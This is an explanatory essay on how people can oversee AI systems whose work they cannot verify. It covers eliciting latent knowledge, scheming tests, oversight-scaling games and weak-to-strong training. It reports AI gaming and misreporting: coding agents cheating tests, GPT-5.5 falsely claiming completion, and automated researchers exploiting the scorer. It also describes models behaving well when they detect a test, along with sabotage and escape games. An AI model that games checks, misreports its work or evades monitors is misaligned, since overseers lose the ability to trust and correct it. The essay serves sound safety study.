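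A proof can cover every input. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean. The translation passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every input. Someone still had to define "correct". If the definition required only that decompressing a file gives back the original, a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything.

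Few programs have such proofs, so developers mostly train and grade coding agents with tests, which agents sometimes pass by cheating. Even a low rate of cheating can matter a lot on hard tasks. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in 1% of its attempts. If it can solve a task honestly half the time, about one pass in 51 is a cheat, but if it can solve the task honestly only 1% of the time, half of its passes are cheats. A pass is therefore weakest as evidence on hard tasks, where people most need that evidence. It is also a poor training signal there, since half the rewards in this example go to cheating.

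Developers can hide some tests from the agent and store the rest where it can't edit them, much as comparator keeps the statement of a theorem out of reach of whoever submits the proof. That stops an agent from storing the answers or changing the tests, but it doesn't catch errors on inputs nobody thought to test, such as the year 2100. People can also look for errors by reading the code, but in Wen and colleagues' trial, training on a couple of easy tests produced programs that people found harder to read.

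### Waiting for the result

People can check a hurricane forecast without a proof or any understanding of how it was made, because within five days everyone can see where the storm went. Google DeepMind's forecasting model is a neural network, and nobody can follow its reasoning step by step. Forecasters still have good grounds to rely on it, because it predicted storm paths very well in the 2025 season.

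Three things make it possible to judge a storm-forecasting model by its results. The results come soon, so a single season provides many forecasts to score. Failure during testing does little harm, because forecasters can run a new model alongside the old ones for as long as they like before using it to decide on evacuations. And the score, which is the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions, is close to what people care about, though a small error matters more near a city than over open water. People still decide when to issue a warning.

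Many questions lack at least one of these conditions:

| Question | Do results come soon? | Is failure affordable? | Does the measure match what people care about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will this storm be in five days? | Yes | Yes, while other forecasts are available | Closely |
| Is a diet of only bison and broccoli healthy? | No | Perhaps, for a few volunteers | Yes, if the trial follows people's health for long enough |
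| Which of two chatbot replies is more accurate, going by users' ratings? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Which of two transit systems should a city build? | No | No | Only partly |

Designing a transit system, Christiano and colleagues' example, meets none of the conditions for replacing human judgement with an experiment. Results take years, and the city can't easily tear up a railway that turns out to be in the wrong place. Passenger numbers are easy to count, but they leave out people who never travel because the nearest station is too far away. The city also builds only one of the two designs, so it never finds out how the other would have done. By contrast, weather models can all forecast the same storm, and people can then check which forecast was closest.

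When a question would take too long to answer, people can sometimes test an AI on a related question that can be answered sooner. An AI that recommends transit systems could first predict next year's passenger numbers on existing lines in fifty cities, and planners would know within a year how far to trust those predictions. This would test its forecasts of demand, but not how it weighs convenience against cost. The AI would have to make its predictions before the figures came out, because it may have read about older results in its training data.

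The chatbot ratings are a more tempting mistake than the railway because they look like an experiment, with thousands of results arriving every day at almost no cost. But they measure whether users liked a reply. Fast results that measure the wrong thing can do more damage than slow ones, because a model can learn from them millions of times before anybody notices.

### Is the gap widening?

If AI improves mainly where an automatic check is available, its abilities should become very uneven. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Wei's law, that AI gets better at tasks in proportion to how verifiable they are, also implies such a gap.

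There is plenty of evidence for a gap in AI's performance between work that a program can check and work that no program can. Leech and colleagues recall that five years before the October release, AI systems struggled with simple primary-school word problems. Now AI proves theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, but Epoch AI found in November that no model's work on Epoch's own research tasks met the standard it expects of employees. The Unique Games paper shows the gap within a single piece of work. The model's proof was correct, which a computer can check, but it was so badly written that a specialist could hardly read it, and no program can reliably check whether an explanation is clear.

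A task can still be hard when its results are easy to check, because a proof checker can reject bad proofs without supplying the idea for a good one. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and reported progress on 372. By OpenAI's own count, the model fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of the problems it tried.

It is less clear that the gap is growing. In Epoch's first round of tests, the best models met 65% of the criteria on average. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If Epoch graded both rounds alike, models are improving quickly at open-ended work too, and the gap could be narrowing in some fields even as the results in mathematics become more impressive. Nobody has a common scale for comparing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a better research plan.

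The two kinds of progress also differ in how far anyone can trust the measurements. A model's persuasiveness has no effect on whether the kernel accepts its proof. Scores for open-ended work depend on human graders, and Epoch's graders knew their own tasks very well. With less expert graders, a model that had learned to hide its mistakes would get higher scores, and the gap would seem to be closing when it wasn't.

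## Which tasks stay out of reach even with all this help?

Epoch's graders could catch poor work because they knew what good work on their own tasks looks like. On some tasks nobody knows that, and decomposition, search and reference manuals only partly make up for it. The table sorts these tasks by what goes wrong:

| Why help falls short | Example | Evidence so far | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
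| The model has information that no training signal reaches | Does the camera show what is really in the vault? | Argument, and a theorem about training on behaviour alone | Reading the model's internal activity |
| The parts still need judgement, or share an assumption | Is the next AI model safe? | Argument and arithmetic | Mapping which studies rely on the same assumptions |
| People lack a concept, or don't expect the kind of mistake | A forecast based on a law nobody has discovered | Mostly argument, with some encouraging results from chess | Teaching people the concept, AI critics |
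| Nobody agrees on what a good answer is | How much does a death in 10,000 years matter? | Argument, and a long history of disagreement | Unclear |
| The overseer is much less capable than the AI | A weak model looks for sabotage in a strong model's code | Experiments with AI overseers in simple games | Smaller steps, and games that favour the overseer |

### Information that no training signal reaches

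Suppose a model predicts very accurately what Alice will say next. People can check its predictions by listening to her. The model has probably built up information about what she is thinking to make these predictions, but people can't check a report of her thoughts by listening. They could reward the model for reports that sound plausible and are consistent with each other, but it could earn that reward just as well by working out what its trainers would find believable.

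Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it themselves, or if a model that learned to report things people can check also reports it correctly. All other information is inaccessible. What a computer shows on its screen is accessible, but whether an intruder has taken control of it may not be. People often care more about inaccessible information. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision using quick tests of what it can easily measure. The company would erode whatever it didn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

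In their 2021 report on latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem of the misleading cameras with an imaginary vault, where an AI operates the machinery to protect a diamond. People approve plans whose predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal. A plan too complicated for them to follow might swap the diamond for a fake. The video would still look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the model must have represented the swap somewhere.

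People could add a "reporter", a part of the model that learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on plans simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training: a direct translator, which puts the prediction model's information about the diamond into words, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

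| Is the diamond still there? | Simple plan, diamond safe | Simple plan, obvious theft | Complicated plan, diamond swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

They differ only in the last column, and people can't supply the right answers there. If the people labelling the simple plans make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes.

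Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would distinguish a reporter that answers honestly from one that simulates a human observer. For instance, one person could operate the vault and try to fool another. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, while the observer considers three others and sees nothing wrong. The operator then supplies the correct label, so a reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, would give the right one. That reporter would still miss an attack that uses physics unknown to people, such as an odd property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

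Debate and amplification might teach people the missing physics. The report assumes for the sake of argument that these methods work perfectly, so that AI assistants do honest research and explain it well. Even then, people might not keep up with what AI systems learn, because gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights to fit data, may give a network some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than research needs. Training a future version of AlphaFold to predict how proteins fold might take much less computation than training an AI that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. In the vault, a debate could fail because neither debater has the explanation the judge needs, even though the prediction model uses the relevant facts. A developer could pay for the extra research, but others would have strong incentives to build the cheaper system.

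These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, so we can't infer from their counterexamples how often the method would fail in practice.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves part of the argument as a theorem. In one of its examples, a model is trained on an engineer's verdicts to judge whether programs are correct. Even if every verdict is right, the model may learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of whether the program works. The two differ only on programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem covers any training method that selects models only by their performance in training. If the evaluator would be wrong in even one kind of situation outside the training data, no such method can guarantee an honest model.

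The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the model can learn their pattern. A model that earns the highest possible score must then reproduce those mistakes, so it can't be honest. Friedl and colleagues call a model honest if it gives whichever answer is most probable according to its own picture of the world, even if that answer is wrong.

The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible after perfect feedback, but not that it is likely. It also does not rule out a developer choosing between models using something other than their behaviour, such as what happens inside them.

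Researchers have made progress on looking inside models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested models that hold a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, and don't reveal it when asked. An auditor with information from inside the model guessed the secret more often than one who saw only its replies. Certain prompting tricks worked better still. Sometimes there is nothing to find inside, because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret.

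*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer plain questions about another model's internal activity. They beat earlier methods of examining a model's internals on all three secret-keeping tasks, and matched or beat the best prompting methods on two of them. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on another model's activity can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts, though one might expect that training to improve its answers.

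*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews other evidence that models contain more than they report. For example, models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and researchers have found, without using labelled answers, patterns of internal activity that track the truth. The paper proposes training a model on judgements from overseers of varying quality and telling it how good each overseer is. Users would ask for the answer that an ideal overseer would approve. The model would have to extrapolate, since nobody can supply examples of an ideal overseer's judgements.

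In all the secret-keeping tests, the researchers had planted the secret, so they could check what their tools found. The results are good evidence that tools can read some information that a model doesn't report, but weaker evidence that they can read facts no person knows. People can train and test these tools only on answers they can check, so a tool might learn to report what its trainers would believe, as the vault's reporter might.

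Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the vault report. ARC wants to explain step by step why a network behaves as it does in training, and to use that explanation to predict when its behaviour will change. For instance, the explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

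The plan assumes that every striking pattern in a computation has an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern, which he thinks is less likely than not. If the second assumption holds, a search similar to gradient descent could find the explanations, which would largely answer the worry that gradient descent produces models that people can't understand. Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete.

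The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still a long way from explaining a large language model. It has been working on methods for estimating the behaviour of networks with random weights, and has set up a public contest to improve these methods. *Low probability estimation* explains the conjecture behind this work, which is that if people can estimate something by running a network on random inputs, they can estimate it at least as well by analysing the network's structure.

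A discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a difficulty that remains even if that is true. An explanation of limited size has to cover any hidden scheming in the model, even though the scheming doesn't affect the model's performance, while leaving out other things that are equally irrelevant to performance. In a 2026 reply, ARC described its answers to such questions as much clearer than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting.

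### When the parts still need judgement

People would very much like help deciding whether a new AI model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps study the next. The research produces an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, the developer releases the model, which then helps assess its successor.

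Since a real test would be too dangerous, researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models with planted faults. Someone then has to judge how well these results apply to the model the researchers are worried about.

Decomposition makes part of this easier. One person can check an experiment's code and another its statistics. But one of the sub-questions will be how far results from a small model trained to lie apply to a large model that may have learned to scheme by itself. Experts could reasonably disagree about that, and splitting the question further may only produce more questions of the same sort. A debate could lead the judge to this question, but no line of code or quotation would settle it.

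Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is still worthwhile if people judge each part more reliably than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true in safety research. Other sciences can tolerate many bad judgements because later experiments expose them. This works well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In safety research, a mistake might be exposed by the release of a dangerous model.

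People can also judge each study correctly but combine the results incorrectly. Suppose a developer has ten reassuring studies of its next model. If the model were dangerous, each study would have a 10% chance of wrongly reassuring the developer. If these errors were independent, the chance of all ten would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. There is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, and if it is, every study will be reassuring whatever the model is like. The chance that all ten are wrongly reassuring is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher than if their errors were independent. Each study may still have only a 10% chance of error, so reading them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

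More studies of the same kind would hardly help, because even a hundred would leave a 5% risk. One study that had the same 10% chance of error but didn't depend on the theory would cut the risk to about 0.5%. So it is very important to know which assumptions the studies share.

Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, but others are harder to see. For example, copies of one model may have written all the papers, or the reviewers may share a bias. Groups of studies can depend on each other even when no two of them seem connected. These connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

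A cautious developer could assume the worst, that all the errors happen together. This is safe, but ten studies would then count for no more than one, so the risk would stay at 10%. The 4% limit in the earlier example of a drug that most published studies find effective is cautious in the same way, because it holds however the studies' errors are connected. To get a much lower figure, people have to establish that some of the errors are independent, which requires another judgement.

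Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to make this easier. Safety engineers already draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and people could do the same for AI research. An AI could pick out the few studies that matter most, though people would then depend on its choice. It could also design a small set of new studies that captures what a large body of research found, so that people would have far fewer results to combine. The new studies would be scored on how well another AI could predict the original conclusions from them alone.

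The case for this limit is based on argument and arithmetic, and experiments could test it. One proposal is to measure how well AI agents forecast groups of connected events, whose outcomes people can later check.

### Concepts people lack and mistakes they don't expect

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but has not discovered Newton's mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary observations, and it accurately predicts the planets' movements many days ahead. They can check its forecasts every night. But if the network contains something equivalent to the law of gravity, they can't ask about it because they don't have the concept.

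Two AIs could debate in terms of gravity, but the judge would have to learn some mechanics first. Physics students do this every year, so a missing concept isn't always a permanent barrier. It does make each judgement slow. Spending a year learning a concept might be reasonable for one very important decision, but not if the next decision needs a different concept. Decomposition doesn't solve this problem if no helper has time to learn the concept.

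A missing concept is different from a missing instrument. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle identified it through a telescope, near the calculated position. Astronomers already knew what a planet was, so a better view was enough. Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that measures distances with a laser and sends the raw readings to its operator. The operator has the same data as the drone's AI but can't tell an object's shape from the readings. Software that turned them into a picture would solve that problem, because people understand shapes.

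Christiano and colleagues raise a harder objection to a reference manual. The manual that best predicts the vault's video might have no entry for diamonds or robbers, because it describes the world in completely different terms. People who followed it could predict every frame and still not know whether the diamond was safe. Neither part of a manual's score requires it to keep the concepts people care about. This objection applies however long people are willing to read, unlike the worry that knowledge in a network is too hard to put into text.

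The report doesn't treat this as hopeless. It compares the situation to aliens giving us the code of the simulation they built to run our universe. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover those rules by themselves. With the code, they could look for the parts that correspond to familiar objects, and might find them within a few years. The right match might be obvious once they found it. But an AI can also search for a match that people will merely find convincing, so they would need a way to tell the two apart, and nobody has described one that works in every case.

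Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the developer and the model divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, it isn't clear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something the model has no variable for.

The chess experiment with AlphaZero gives some reason to hope that people can learn unfamiliar ideas from examples. But the players and AlphaZero already had the same definitions of a bishop and of winning, so we can't infer from the experiment what would happen without those shared definitions.

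AI can also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, even on subjects they understand. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". A model that can see the file name has a strong hint that it is being tested, and may behave well for that reason. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not check for it and would then think the experiment was sound and its result reassuring.

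Anyone could fix that mistake once they noticed it, so a good AI critic would help. Other leaks are harder to find. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test by its style, even if no file name identifies it. A critic that picks up the same clues might warn people, or it might miss the problem for the same reason the agent that wrote the test did. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. This would show which kinds of error people miss.

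They also expect that making very capable AI safe may involve arguments that people can't follow at all, based on unfamiliar concepts or on rules of thumb drawn from enormous amounts of data. This is still a prediction, but if nobody can follow an argument that an AI is safe, there is no equivalent of a proof checker to verify it.

### Questions with no agreed standard

Suppose a government can spend a billion pounds on hospitals now or on storing nuclear waste more securely for the next 10,000 years. Geologists and doctors can estimate how many deaths each option would prevent. The decision also depends on how much a death in 10,000 years matters compared with one today. Decomposition usefully separates that question from the factual ones but doesn't answer it. No experiment can answer it, and a reference manual that fits all known data could be compatible with any answer.

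Debate has a different problem, which is that it may stop too early. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and the nature of philosophy, compares traditional philosophy to a debate that never ends, in which people propose ideas, others object, and others object to the objections. Dai suggests that this would make sense if philosophy were a general way of solving problems that takes an enormous amount of computation. If a debate ends after a fixed number of rounds, the judge might have changed sides after one more. Training on the verdict would then teach a model what persuades people in that many rounds.

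People's own views are also an unreliable guide. Suppose judges approve of a plan that will save 200 of 600 patients, but reject the same plan when they read that 400 will die. An AI trained on their ratings would learn to describe its plans in terms of lives saved. Someone could point out the inconsistency, and the judges would have to change one of their answers, but logic alone wouldn't be enough to decide which. AI is likely to be very useful for finding such conflicts, but much less useful as an authority on how to resolve them.

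HCH, an idealized person who can consult copies of themselves without limit, gives an overseer a target. But two people might think for a thousand years and still disagree, or each might talk themselves into something terrible.

In a podcast, the research group Forethought discusses whether people could tell if an AI were better than any human at philosophy. A moral argument, unlike a chess game, has no final result to settle the matter. If people reject moral conclusions that seem weird, training may lock in a mediocre view that sounds familiar. If they accept weird conclusions because the AI is supposed to be wiser than they are, they give up their only check on it.

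Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, agrees that people generally can't verify answers to philosophical questions, but sees reasons to think AI could answer them well anyway. One possible reason is that philosophy uses general skills. A reply to Dai's post *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* mentions precise reasoning and noticing one's own confusion, which AI also needs for other work. An AI might learn these skills on problems with checkable answers and then apply them to philosophy. But the reply raises the skills' generality as a difficulty, because it may be hard to make AI better at philosophy without making it more capable at everything else too.

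Dai doubts that the same methods will work equally well for science and philosophy, because people understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does. One question in Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, is whether people must understand how philosophy works before they can trust AI's answers to crucial questions about the long-run future. If they must, the help they need depends on an unsolved philosophical problem.

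Perhaps some of these questions have no right answer. One of Dai's critics suggests that Dai may be confusing uncertainty about a fact with indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning. If so, people would need to make a choice in the nuclear waste example, and an AI couldn't discover it for them. The AI could still explain the consequences of each choice, but it would be a mistake to train it as though there were a correct answer and the raters knew it.

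Dai doesn't think people can keep these questions apart from the work of making AI safe, and *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists philosophical competence among the things AI needs to help with safety research. That competence could cause trouble, because an AI that is good at philosophy might come to doubt the values its developers gave it. A reply to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests using one system for philosophical research, another to plan on people's behalf, and simple tools that just follow instructions. The commenter wasn't sure that this would avoid the conflict. In another discussion, someone describes Dai's own preference as pausing AI while people find ways to make humans more intelligent, which would make the overseers themselves more capable.

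The case for this limit rests on argument and on centuries of disagreement among philosophers about many of the same questions. It is also the only limit for which nobody has proposed a convincing test, because a test would need answers that people already agree are right.

### When the gap in ability grows

Even on a task with a clear right answer, an overseer may not be good enough. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. It used games between language models in which one side, the Guard, tries to keep control and the other, Houdini, tries to get past it.

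The researchers used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has 10 to 1 odds of winning, or about a 91% chance. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. For every game, they also rated each model once as Guard and once as Houdini, and fitted lines showing how these ratings rose with general ability. The last column below gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed if Houdini were 400 points more capable than the original Guard.

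| Game | The overseer's job | What happened as models became more capable | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one killer among them | Both sides improved, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side after reading a debate | Judges improved, debaters didn't become harder to judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden sabotage in a program | Both sides improved, the saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
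| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Monitors improved, the escaping AI didn't | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. Debate still appears to be much the safest of the games, but a random player would almost never win the others. Stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters didn't fool a given judge more often, which is encouraging. On one of the four sets of questions, however, stronger judges did hardly any better than weaker ones.

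In the sabotage game, more capable models did better because they were better at writing sabotage that worked, meaning that the program passed its normal tests but failed on an input the saboteur had chosen. They didn't hide the sabotage any better, so their progress was less alarming than it looks. Once nearly all models can write working sabotage, the trend might level off, unless they also learn to hide it.

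The estimates already allow for intermediate overseers. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee a stronger one still, much as in Leike's levels of assistants. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps doesn't always help. Suppose a game is even when both sides are equally capable, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. A single 400-point step succeeds about 9% of the time. Each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time.

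If the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step and 58% with two. With four steps, the success rate falls to 52% because there are more chances to fail. Splitting the gap into steps therefore helps mainly when the game already favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues conclude that people should look for forms of oversight that start with such an advantage and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the AI.

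The risk of failure also accumulates when oversight is repeated. If the 5% risk from the ten studies that rely on one theory applied afresh to each new generation of models, and a single failure meant losing control permanently, the chance of keeping control would fall below half after 14 generations.

These are the only limits here for which experiments give figures, but the experiments differ greatly from the real problem. Every overseer was a language model, so the games don't measure how well people would do with AI help. Engels and colleagues told models to act deceptively instead of training them to, and the models acted out an escape in a story rather than attempting a real one. The sabotage was often obvious to a human reader. The debaters always argued against each other, while more advanced ones might cooperate to deceive the judge. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect which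 answers people like. The success rates were calculated from the fitted lines, and the experiments covered only single steps, so mistakes that carry over from one step to the next could make the true rates higher or lower.

Real oversight could also combine several defences, or let the overseer spend far more time than the AI did. Christiano expects such methods to fail eventually, when people who are given advice they can't trust no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. He says nobody knows when that will be, but he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

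## Should AI be kept to tasks that people can judge?

If people may one day fail to recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out, AI developers could choose to stop before reaching that point. Under the weak form of the cautious premise, they would not train AI on human approval for tasks that people judge badly. Under the strong form, they would not use AI at all for work that nobody can judge, however the AI learned to do it.

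### Faults that nobody sees

The best argument for restraint is that people can correct a fault only if they notice it. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and now chief scientist of the non-profit Resolution, gave an example in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. In about 2022, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. The team then trained it to write poetry as well, and found that it would readily write horribly racist poems. Anyone could see what was wrong with them, so the team knew that the training needed to change. If nobody had been able to recognise the fault, the team would have thought the training had worked.

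People can detect some faults only when they already know the answer. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. The companies could count these cases because they knew the tasks had no honest solution. A customer who set an impossible task by accident might have accepted the work.

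Irving expects a shift when models begin to supply much of the feedback that trains their successors. He thinks that if a perfectly good superintelligent model could go back in time and supervise its own training, the training would work, perhaps even with today's methods. But in reality the weaker model comes first and has to supervise the stronger one. If the weaker model behaves well enough, it may correct its successor's faults, and each generation may be better than the last; otherwise it may reward faults like its own, and they may grow. Irving doesn't know which will happen, and he points out that the evidence so far comes from models that are still worse than people in many ways.

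A model trained to satisfy a judge it has outgrown could pick up bad habits. Irving compares this to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. He used to be a good amateur player, and found that he also got worse if he played too many weak opponents. The comparison assumes that the judge stays the same, but AI companies hope to improve the judge along with the model. They would then need a way to tell whether the judge was improving fast enough.

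### A gate on understanding

People can also lose track of work that is well within their abilities, simply because there is too much of it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect this to happen long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They proposed in October that AI companies should continue a piece of automated research only while the people responsible for it can show that they understand it. An audit would go like this:

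1. Independent auditors with access to the company's internal systems choose a piece of work, such as a change to the way a model is trained. They choose some of the work at random.
2. They study it, and then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. For up to about ninety minutes, those people explain how the work was designed, how it behaves and what the results were. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. Different people can answer different questions, as long as somebody can answer each important one.
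4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
5. After a failure, the company pauses the work and any release that depends on it until the team has put the problem right. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

A fairly small number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of all projects would fail, the chance that 17 random audits all miss them is 0.75¹⁷, or under 1%. If only one project in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits to be equally sure of finding one.

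Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are reviewing code less carefully. They compared changes made in early 2024 and mid-2026 to open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Reviewers may therefore be writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. These were public projects, so the figures don't show how closely staff at AI companies read code.

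Using AI may also make people worse at judging its work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading code and finding bugs, and were not significantly faster on average. If the same happens in AI companies, people there will be able to judge a narrower range of tasks unless they work to keep their skills.

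An audit tests whether people understand the work, not whether it is right. The proposed grading treats errors of scientific judgement separately, so a team can pass while drawing the wrong conclusion. A nineteenth-century physicist, for example, could have given an excellent explanation of the aether, which doesn't exist. The auditors also don't expect anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. Requiring teams to pass the audit would stop people from approving research they haven't understood, but it wouldn't stop research that everyone involved has misjudged.

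No company has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take three months and require about 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 from the company. That seems a modest amount of time for a first test, and the company would not have to stop any work.

### Can a model outgrow its teacher?

The first objection to restraint is that what a model learns on tasks people can judge may carry over to tasks they can't. More surprisingly, a model trained on flawed judgements may do better than the judge. If so, even the weak form of the premise is too strong, because unreliable approval might be good enough to train on.

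Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do without the small model's mistakes.

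Their measure is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives it as a formula, which in plain words is:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the small teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the large student gets 75% right after learning from the teacher's labels and 90% after learning from correct answers. With the teacher's labels, the student gained 15 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, so the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the student had only copied its teacher, and 1 if it had reached 90% using the teacher's labels.

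| Task | Share of the gap that the student recovered |
|---|---|
| Language questions, with a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student | About half, or nearly 80% with an added incentive to be confident |
| Chess puzzles | Almost none with the smallest teachers, and over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% |

The added incentive rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the teacher disagreed.

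A student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a lot from training on text, and it may need the teacher's labels only to identify the task. The teacher's mistakes can also be hard to learn. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students.

But the method did badly in the last row of the table, the setting most like ordinary training on human ratings. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models without new techniques. That supports the weak form of the premise, at least for now.

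The experiment may also make the problem look easier than it is. Large models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may imitate a person's mistakes much more easily than a small model's. Human-level skill may also be easier to bring out than superhuman skill, because the training data contains many examples of good human work and none of superhuman work.

Other researchers have found more specific weaknesses. In an image-recognition test described in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the share recovered fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a student can become confidently wrong in its teacher's blind spots, a problem that a good average score may hide. If the teacher were human, nobody would notice those mistakes.

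### Nine agents and an answer key

In 2026, AI agents made rapid progress on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chatbot replies. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student model had four billion. The two people reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing ideas and code, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

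One of their methods kept the half of the data on which the teacher's labels best matched how the student already grouped similar examples. It reached 0.75. The human researchers hadn't thought of the method, but could understand it once they saw it.

The 0.97 score probably overstates the progress, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and adjust their methods to the test. The methods' scores on new kinds of data are a fairer measure. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and lowered performance on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that a better way of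 questioning the model would have helped.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some found the right answer to a question by changing their answer, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score rose. Others ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or trained from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries.

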